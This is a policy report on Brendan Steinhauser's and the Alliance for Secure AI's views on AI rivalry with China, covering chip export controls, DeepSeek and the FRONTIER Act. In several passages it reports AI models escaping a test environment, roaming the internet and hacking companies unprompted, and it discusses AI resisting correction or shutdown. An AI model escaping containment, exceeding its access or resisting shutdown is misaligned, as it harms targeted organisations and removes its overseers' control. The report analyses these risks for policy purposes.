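# Brendan Steinhauser on AI competition with China and national security

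## Who Steinhauser is and what he says about competing with China

Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican political strategist from Texas who founded and runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. The Alliance campaigns for rules on advanced AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and companies' work on their successors. Steinhauser's position on China is roughly that the United States should stay ahead in AI without building systems that people cannot control. The case for staying ahead comes mostly from documents that the Alliance issued as an organisation, while the warnings about control come from Steinhauser himself.

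### From the Tea Party to AI

Steinhauser became known as an early organiser of the Tea Party, a movement for lower taxes and smaller government that emerged on the American right in 2009. According to his biography in the Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team*, he directed federal and state campaigns for the activist group FreedomWorks, travelled to more than 40 states for it, and was the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington on 12 September 2009. In 2012 he and his wife, Randan, opened a public relations and political consulting firm. He has run campaigns for three Texas Republicans, Senator John Cornyn (for re-election in 2014) and Representatives Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul. He has a master's degree in statecraft and international affairs, joined the Texas State Guard in 2020, and sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

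The Alliance launched in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign aimed at the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) reported on 30 June that the group made two spots. The one for Fox News and Newsmax showed Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity (Musk answered "likely 20 percent"), followed by Steve Bannon on technology workers losing their jobs. The one for MSNBC and CNN showed the podcaster Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about work. None of the clips The Hill described mentions China, which is a little surprising for the Fox audience, given how often Republican politicians cite China to justify AI policy.

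The Alliance also deliberately hired staff from different political backgrounds. The communications director came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian-leaning youth group, and the press secretary from the Democratic National Committee. In September 2025, Politico described the Alliance as a bipartisan group pushing a "middle-ground approach" to AI guardrails, citing its support for limits on selling advanced chips to China and its opposition to a moratorium on state AI laws.

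That description is more than a year old, and the group has since taken a harder line. *Shifting the Narrative*, an undated International Business Times profile published after the launch, said the Alliance was not calling for a halt to AI innovation. On 12 November 2026, it and three other organisations asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

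### Loss of control, superintelligence and compute

Steinhauser's main worry is losing control of AI, so that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. This can happen without anyone building a malicious machine. Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so its goals can differ from the ones they intended. A capable enough system might then resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goals. Researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment".

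Some evidence supports this worry. Swenson mentions recent incidents in which AI agents hacked companies and government websites, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company on its own. Such an incident shows a model doing serious damage that nobody asked for, though it falls short of loss of control as long as people can still stop the system.

The worry grows as AI systems become more capable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" much more loosely, as its name for all AI. Steinhauser often mentions superintelligence together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can.

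Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. It matters to the rivalry with China because the United States can withhold it more easily than any other ingredient of AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that American models are clearly ahead in overall performance in 2026 and that Chinese laboratories are short of compute, partly because the US limits chip sales and partly because they have less money. The Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

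### The argument, and who makes which part of it

Steinhauser's position is that AI matters to national power and that China must not lead in it. He also holds that speed alone is not enough to win, because a system that nobody controls endangers whoever builds it. No single document contains the whole argument, so this summary combines several, some of them his and some the Alliance's.

The claims about national power and Chinese leadership come from the Alliance for Secure AI. *Our Priorities*, the group's undated statement of aims, presents AI as both a strategic opportunity and a security risk. The group argues that the chips and systems behind American innovation can also reach adversaries, who could use them for autonomous weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance. To keep its lead, it says, the United States must keep its most advanced technology from adversaries, with controls that are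 "targeted enough to preserve American competitiveness and innovation". The Alliance takes the same position in *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, an open letter to President Trump, Vice President Vance and leaders in Congress. The letter dates from July 2025, since it says the administration's AI Action Plan is due "later this month". It calls the United States "the leading superpower" and asks for strong controls on chip exports so that adversaries cannot use American technology to build their own advanced AI.

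Both texts refer to "adversaries" without naming China. Readers in Washington would understand that to mean China, and the Alliance's position on chip sales to China makes the meaning clear enough. Still, the group has argued for American leadership in general terms. It has written much more about denying technology to rivals than about how large a lead the country needs or what the lead is for.

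Steinhauser's fullest remarks of his own on controlling AI are in the International Business Times profile and in The Village Voice's *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, which is also undated. Both pieces are promotional in tone and no interviewer presses him, so they show the message he wants to spread but give little evidence of how he would answer an objection. "You don't build AGI without understanding how to control it," he told the Village Voice, adding that its makers must know how to shut it off. He compared building it without that knowledge to building an aeroplane with no landing system. He said that if the big AI companies mean to build something smarter than humans, they had "better solve alignment, and they are not even close".

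He did not tie this danger to any country. The Alliance did so in the July 2025 letter, where it listed the risks to America of racing without safeguards: people misusing AI, systems at odds with the country's goals, and "even systems that go rogue, leaving our data and infrastructure vulnerable". The infrastructure is American, and so, by implication, are some of the systems. The whole argument depends on this link, because if an uncontrolled system harms its builder first, America does not win by building it before China does.

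Steinhauser told the Village Voice that AI laboratories are in a race to build AGI, and that "when there's a race, people cut corners". He warned International Business Times about the risks of "moving too fast and thinking too little", and said that without security "the innovation collapses under its own weight". Neither profile mentions China. The Alliance applied a similar concern to competition between countries in a letter, writing that "America cannot launch itself headfirst into an AI arms race with its adversaries" without first having protections in place. In the same letter, the group wanted laboratories to prove that they were reducing the dangers of their systems, even if doing so slowed them down.

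Steinhauser's argument against careless racing is harder to apply to countries than to companies. If OpenAI and Google cut corners to beat each other, Congress can pass a law that slows both at once, so neither loses ground to the other, but it cannot do the same to a laboratory in Hangzhou. Someone who accepts his argument can still reply that American caution only helps if China is also cautious or is too far behind to take advantage. The Brookings figures give him part of an answer, because a country with a lead can give up some of it for safety. The rest has to come from policy: limits on chip sales to keep the lead wide, safety rules that do not give it away, and the agreement between Washington and Beijing that Steinhauser was calling for by September 2026.

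### Between the sprinters and the sceptics

Steinhauser has a contributor's page, *Brendan Steinhauser*, at the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet that has published arguments for developing AI as fast as possible. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion piece of 25 November 2025, argues that the country has no option but to advance as quickly as it can, because the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a geopolitical race for control. In another Examiner piece, *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, the foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns writes that the contest has "no second place". President Trump holds a similar view. He has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that slowing would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

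Durns ends his column with a worry much like Steinhauser's. He quotes the historian Henry Adams, who predicted that man would one day build engines "beyond his strength to control", and concludes that it may matter enormously whether a free society or a totalitarian one masters the science first. Steinhauser would presumably ask what "masters" means, since the political system of the country that built the engine matters much less if nobody can control it.

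Others think racing is itself a mistake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" that America must run as fast as possible because China will win if it slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that racing to superintelligence risks mass job loss, a world war and AIs that nobody can control. He said the American and Chinese governments should agree on a verified slowdown.

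Some of these critics also doubt that "race" describes the situation. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word obscures the differences between two strategies. Private investment drives American AI and state planning drives Chinese AI, and the United States leads in software and agents while China leads in AI for physical machines. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines who benefits from the word. It opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, so the same person can evidently be enthusiastic about the race and alarmed about where it leads.

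Steinhauser shares the first camp's goal of American leadership, and his group wants to deny rivals chips, but he agrees with the second camp that racing makes people careless. His position has moved from the midpoint between the two. In 2025 the Alliance was asking mainly for testing, transparency and export limits, which someone in the first camp could reluctantly accept. The later call for a deal with Beijing, and the lawsuit to freeze new models that followed, put Steinhauser and his group much closer to Kokotajlo.

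### One race or two

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works on AI policy, offered Congress a neater way to reconcile the two halves of this position. In testimony on 25 June 2025, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he told a committee on competition with China that the country is in two AI races with Beijing. The first is a familiar kind of commercial and military contest, which he wants America to win through tighter protection of its technology and "deregulation and acceleration". The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation. He said it "cannot be won – only survived", whichever country gets there first. He therefore promised to out-compete China but was open to narrow talks on superintelligence, and perhaps a deal if the two sides could verify it.

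Like Beall, Kahl and Mitre divide the AI race into several races. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, published in July 2025, they counted at least five, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to spread it through the economy and to shape the world's technology. They argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win, because a country can invent the best model and then fail to use it well. Steinhauser's conclusion is similar, but his concern is that nobody may be able to steer the best model.

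Steinhauser does not draw Beall's distinction in either profile, nor does the Alliance in its letter or its priorities. The letter describes a single "AI arms race", with the same safeguards meant to cover all of it. Beall's distinction would suit much of what Steinhauser wants, since it explains how someone can favour both beating China and bargaining with it. It would fit less well with the Alliance's domestic policy, because Beall wants to deregulate for the sake of the first race, whereas the Alliance wants baseline testing of advanced models before and after release.

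The two races are also hard to tell apart. The same companies are selling AI to businesses and armies and trying to build superintelligence, and they use the same chips and successive versions of the same models for both. How much this matters depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Steinhauser told the Village Voice that leading experts thought AGI and superintelligence could arrive "within the next decade or two", which would leave years to compete hard on ordinary products before the dangerous period began. Kokotajlo, speaking in July 2026, thought superintelligence was probably only a few years off. If he is right, a government that tells its companies to win the race on ordinary products is already telling them to race to superintelligence.

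## Whether to sell advanced chips to China, and what DeepSeek shows

Limits on chip sales burden American AI laboratories less than any other part of the Alliance for Secure AI's China policy, because they slow a rival without slowing anyone at home. The Alliance wants to keep the most advanced chips from adversaries without holding back American firms. It asks the government to close loopholes that let middlemen divert chips and to secure supply chains against theft and espionage.

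This leaves open which chips count as the most advanced. Hardly anyone in Washington proposes selling China the best chips. Since 2025, the debate has been about chips a step or two below those, and the Alliance's wording could support either side. Steinhauser has said little on the record about any particular chip. The closest statement is the Alliance's July 2025 letter to President Trump, which asked for strong controls. That month, the government let Nvidia resume selling one of the less advanced chips to China.

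### From the H20 to the H200

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, to keep the strongest AI chips out of China. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, responded with the H20, a chip weakened to meet the limits. The H20 became the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*.

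In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too, by requiring a licence for it. Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion as a result, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). In July the administration allowed the sales after all, and in December it approved the H200, a much stronger chip. The Commerce Department formalised that approval on 13 January 2026, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

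Together with other legal measures, the new rule imposed what amounts to a 25 percent export fee, and it capped China's purchases of each chip at half of that chip's US sales, according to CNAS (2026), a defence think tank. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that month that China would not get Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, or the Rubin series due after it. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip". Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

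China then proved hesitant to buy the chips. *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025) cited industry experts who said cybersecurity worries might limit demand. A week before the approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, had said he was not sure Chinese companies would buy the H200 at all, Ahmed reported for Tom's Hardware. In late April 2026, more than four months after the approval, Defense One (2026) described the exports as still in limbo.

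### What a shipment adds

A common published estimate is that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. By that estimate, 100,000 H200s would give China the processing power of 600,000 H20s. CNAS calculated that the January cap would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, which by the same estimate equals about 5.4 million H20s.

If China bought up to the cap of 900,000 H200s, it would probably add more computing power than Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker, can supply in a year. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, David Feith (2026), a former national security official, cited estimates of that year's output, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip: about 6.89 million for American production and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, or about 1 to 2.3 percent as much. Even on the higher estimate for Huawei, the H200s would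 add less than its output only if one B300 were worth more than 5.6 H200s, which would be a very large jump for a single generation of chips.

China has not rushed to reach the cap, though. The six-fold figure also measures raw processing power, which matters most for training. Running a trained model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 does this well, so the improvement over the H20 is smaller for everyday use.

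### Huang's case for selling

Huang has made the opposing argument for longer than anyone, and with the most money at stake. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei in May 2025, according to Quartz. He said the rules had cost Nvidia billions and had given talented Chinese competitors "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. The argument is that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese laboratories keeps them dependent on American technology, while blocking those sales forces them to buy from Huawei and so pay for its next chip.

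Huang put a broader version of his argument to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). His disagreement with the Alliance is therefore narrower than it looks, because both would keep the newest chips at home, though Huang would sell the older ones.

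Beijing's own behaviour supports him to some extent. Trump administration officials told Semafor that the Communist Party's hints about limiting H200 purchases showed it also thought imports would weaken the incentive to build Chinese chips. China can also retaliate. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* notes that China dominates the processing of gallium, which chipmakers need, and that it banned exports of critical minerals to the United States in December 2024. Hsu argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that withholding individual chips matters less than it did, because data centres, electricity and speed of deployment now drive the contest.

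The claim about lost sales is weak for 2026. Suppliers of the main inputs for AI chips have far more orders than they can fill, and some customers are offering double the usual price, according to the Institute for Progress, the think tank that also produced Feith's estimate of American production. The institute thinks H200s made for China are highly likely to take capacity from American customers. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers whatever it cannot sell to Alibaba. Nvidia would lose sales later if supply catches up and China no longer needs its chips.

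The better argument for selling is that it keeps China dependent on American chips, but that requires Beijing's cooperation. Beijing rations imports to protect Huawei, so it has already decided not to become dependent, and it can let in just enough American chips to cover its shortage while its own industry grows. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wants tighter controls, argued in July 2026 that China is using this approach to gain time for a fuller move to domestic chips (FDD 2026). Huang is probably right that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers determined customers. But after four years of controls, Huawei's output is still about 2 percent of America's at best, and Chinese laboratories have been short of chips. That estimate comes from people who favour controls, but it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for Huawei to be anywhere near American output.

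IST complains that policymakers have never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure success. The complaint applies to the Alliance as well. The controls may well fail if the aim is to stop China from ever making good chips, but they seem to be working if the aim is to keep Chinese laboratories short of compute for the next several years.

### Diverted chips and the fight over Huang

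The Alliance's point about diversion became much stronger in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation, and the US intelligence agencies have made no official finding. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, saying that senior government officials had given it input and that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had pushed for his return, and many lawmakers in both parties were furious, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026).

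Megaspeed matters more for chip policy than the affair does. The company acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them on to unknown places, probably including China, according to Tatlow's *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia* (2026). Once the story was out, the government quickly announced a rule against remote access, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (16 November 2026). Remote access had let Chinese companies use advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing any. The government also put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and on 24 November Singapore agreed to cooperate, according to AFP's *US targets chip smuggling to China after Huang's return to scandal-hit Nvidia* (2026).

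On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require companies that rent out computing power to use a tool that verifies who is using the chips and where. It also said it would support efforts in Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, called this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules.

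At the Senate hearing three days later, Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Huang still defended selling older chips to China if the government allows it, which Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called "totally unacceptable".

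Some chips reached China without being smuggled. FDD notes that after the Trump administration suspended a Biden-era rule on chip exports, Chinese firms were able to buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year, and that the Commerce Department admitted this only in May 2026. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that even when a sale is approved, checking who uses the chip becomes nearly impossible once it is in China. Approving only trusted buyers therefore protects less than it appears to.

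### Three bills in Congress

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in November 2025. It would require Nvidia and its competitors to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Executive Gov, an exporter would have to post public notice for at least 15 business days, give preference to domestic buyers able to complete the purchase within 15 days, and confirm that no comparable American order remained unfilled. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang argued against the bill in a meeting with Trump and that lawmakers soon dropped it from that year's defence bill.

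The Chip Security Act would require the most powerful American chips to carry a mechanism that reveals their location. Half a dozen companies endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, so they have an interest in its passage.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of the decision away from the president. According to BISI, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would both have to approve a shipment of advanced chips within 30 days, and existing licences would lapse. Banks introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-lead. FDD Action (2026) lists Republicans and Democrats among the first cosponsors.

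The second and third of these have the better prospects. In July 2026 both were due to go into the Senate's defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to a news story republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The GAIN AI Act was not in that package. By 15 October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The full Senate still had to vote, and the two chambers had to agree on a text. Democrats will lead the next Congress, which *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes as poised to tighten the curbs further.

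Steinhauser has said little on record about any of the three, and the Alliance's statement of priorities names no bill. The Chip Security Act fits that statement best, since it targets diversion and leaves lawful sales alone. The GAIN AI Act fits less well, because the Alliance has promised to spare American firms. Brookings argues that a right of first refusal lowers a chip's value, because foreign buyers negotiate knowing that someone else can take the deal at the last minute. The cost to Nvidia would be small now, while American customers are queuing for chips, but it could rise once the queue is gone, since the law would still be in force.

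### What DeepSeek shows

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it, and it came close to the best model OpenAI then offered the public. Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, because a little-known Chinese laboratory had nearly caught up after more than two years of them.

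The company's hardware suggests the opposite. According to WBHM, the chips DeepSeek used included H20s, so it did some of its work on American chips that the controls still allowed. DeepSeek's founder has said that the bans on advanced chips are the company's main problem. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese firms have publicly described their limited access to chips in similar terms. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, but these statements are hard to reconcile with the view that the controls do nothing. R1 does show that clever engineering can make up for part of a shortage, and that controls that allow sales of a chip as capable as the H20 will not hold a good laboratory back for long.

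In April 2026 the White House offered a further explanation for Chinese progress, accusing China and other foreign nations of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a competing model on the answers, which can cheaply copy much of the original model's ability. Defense One reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then urged the administration to bar exports of chips that would help China do this.

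If the accusation is right, Chinese models are less independent than they look, and their closeness to American ones is weaker evidence about whether chips matter. The Alliance's policy would also have a limit, because guarding chips and supply chains does not stop a laboratory from distilling a model by sending it questions over the internet. It is very hard to judge from outside how much any one Chinese model depends on distillation.

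Estimates usually put China months rather than years behind America in AI, a surprisingly short lag given a gap in chip production of at least forty to one. This is partly because Chinese laboratories supplement Huawei's chips with legally bought Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Some may also be learning from American models. Enforcement could restrict several of these sources, so the lag might grow. But a model's abilities rise slowly as compute increases, and useful research ideas cross borders despite export controls. Controls could plausibly lengthen America's lead, but they are unlikely to lengthen it so much that America could stop worrying about China while it works out how to control its own AI systems.

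Steinhauser has said little or nothing on record about DeepSeek or the Chinese models that followed it. This gap matters because a powerful Chinese open-weight model would combine his two worries. The company that trained it would not be subject to American safety rules, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could recall the weights once they were public.

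## Whether safety rules weaken or strengthen the United States against China

Since Congress cannot bind Chinese laboratories, safety rules could plausibly reduce the United States' lead. Steinhauser denies that the country has to choose between safety and its lead. "Innovation and security must go hand in hand," he told International Business Times. He has published only parts of the argument behind this slogan.

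### How security could help the country compete

The first argument for safety rules is that a company that tests its models and guards them well makes them harder to steal or to turn against their owners. The Alliance asks for both testing and protection against espionage, but the link between them comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. He points out in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI also keeps out Chinese spies. California's SB 53, a safety law, requires the largest developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would copy.

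The need to protect AI models from theft is the strongest part of the case. A stolen model would give China the product of the computing power that chip controls deny it. Events in 2026 also suggest that laboratories are less secure than they thought. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July first escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then moved around the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A spy might find similar flaws from the outside.

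The next step in the argument is that armies and industries can rely only on systems that behave as intended. The Alliance for Secure AI wants systems tested for this, though it does not mention soldiers. Steinhauser comes closer to a military argument in *Will Investing In AI Cost Us Our Humanity?*, an undated Daily Wire column. He quotes a Trump order on giving AI to the armed forces "while ensuring their responsible use", and complains that Silicon Valley's allies in government often ignore that condition. It is mostly an inference from these remarks that commanders who cannot predict how a system will behave will either leave it off or regret using it.

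The last step in the argument, which comes from the Alliance, is that public trust speeds adoption. The Alliance writes that good evaluation builds "the confidence necessary for AI adoption at scale", and it wants America to lead both in advanced AI and in the methods that prove it works. If this is true, it matters a lot, because Alexander thinks China plans to accept slightly worse models and put them to use faster. But buyers mostly care whether a product does the job and what it costs, and they learn little about either from a test for catastrophic risk.

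Steinhauser's fullest statement on China is a June 2025 column, Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025). He invoked Ronald Reagan and "peace through strength", named the Chinese Communist Party among the country's threats, and warned that enemies with advanced AI could build a bioweapon or seize power and water systems. He concluded that America needs safeguards on AI. That conclusion follows if the enemies would use stolen or rented American models, but it is much weaker if they would use their own. He did not argue that rules help America win. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made that argument in July 2026. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that innovation and guardrails are "both" necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

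### Outside checks on AI companies

Houchin was speaking for a bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would make the biggest developers submit to safety checks by an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the draft, an IVO would check whether a company follows its published risk framework and whether the framework is good enough, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

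Steinhauser supported this. His sentence in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) is garbled, but he evidently meant that not using IVOs is riskier than relying on them. He has said little or nothing on the record about the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, although it describes the idea in much more detail.

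Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license an IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

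The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include loss of control. An IVO that found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

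King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the design because it keeps detailed technical standards, which would soon be outdated, out of the statute. Its weakness is that each company would choose its own IVO, much as bond issuers choose the agencies that rate them, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The bill discourages leniency by revoking the licence of an IVO whose approved models prove unsafe, unless the IVO had flagged the fault and the company had ignored it.

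Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Examiner that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk. His concern is reasonable, and it also applies to competition with China, because every outsider with access to a laboratory's systems is another target for spies. The FRONTIER Act lets companies impose only narrow security rules on their IVOs.

Congress has moved slowly. Committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. However, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate AI companies more (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

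### State laws and the White House framework

The June draft also contained a three-year ban on state laws that regulate the development of AI models. Steinhauser opposed this preemption, or overriding, of state law. He praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He told the Examiner that states should continue to lead. The Alliance had already opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill and a similar executive order that December. In June 2026 it asked Congress for a minimum federal standard that states could build on.

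Steinhauser gave the example that states already do far more to protect children and consumers. The example did not quite fit, because the draft exempted laws on how people use or deploy AI, though some critics thought its ban would reach further in practice. Trahan's office said it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. The July bill partly meets Steinhauser's objection. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors, and stops states from adding duties only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would lose the power to tighten those duties if the federal version proved weak.

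He was much harsher about the White House's four-page legislative framework of 20 March 2026. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI, prepared it, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). They wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which they called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications" (quoted in the *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* noted that the framework did not address out-of-control AI agents.

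The Washington Times (2026) reported that Steinhauser accused Sacks of doing "the bidding of Big Tech" and said the plan gave "no path to accountability" for developers whose products cause harm. He spoke to PBS about companies that hope to replace human workers. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he criticized the plan's effects on Americans but did not address its national-security argument for keeping states from regulating AI.

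### The case that rules would lose the race

That reason has powerful supporters. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

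These men are making several claims, and the evidence for each is different. One claim is about compliance costs. The White House argues that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation and hurt the country against China, according to KEYT. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". But he thinks a single federal law could do some good. His objection is to having fifty different sets of rules, so it applies more to Steinhauser's defence of state laws than to his support for IVOs.

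Hegseth worries that safety rules would delay American laboratories while China may keep going. This assumes that Beijing leaves its own companies alone. Tse, who runs the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, disputes that in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* and calls it "flawed logic" to skip safety on the grounds that China does. If he is right, American rules would set the United States back less than Hegseth fears, because Chinese laboratories would face rules too.

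The remaining claim is that large firms will capture the rules and use them against competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, makes the argument at length in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, predicting a "regulatory thicket that only Anthropic can navigate". Swanson (2026) calls a partnership of government and "Big AI" in the name of safety "the ultimate threat" in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

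The FRONTIER Act is a poor example of regulatory capture, at least in its direct costs. Its heaviest duties fall on the few companies that spend billions, and a start-up would pay nothing for an IVO. But large firms could still shape the standards that everyone later has to meet. Leamer's argument about price is stronger. He thinks most businesses will happily take 80 percent of the best model's ability at 20 percent of the cost, so the real danger is that cheap Chinese models become the world's default. Frontier safety rules would do little to prevent that or, if he is right, to cause it.

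### What the rules would cost

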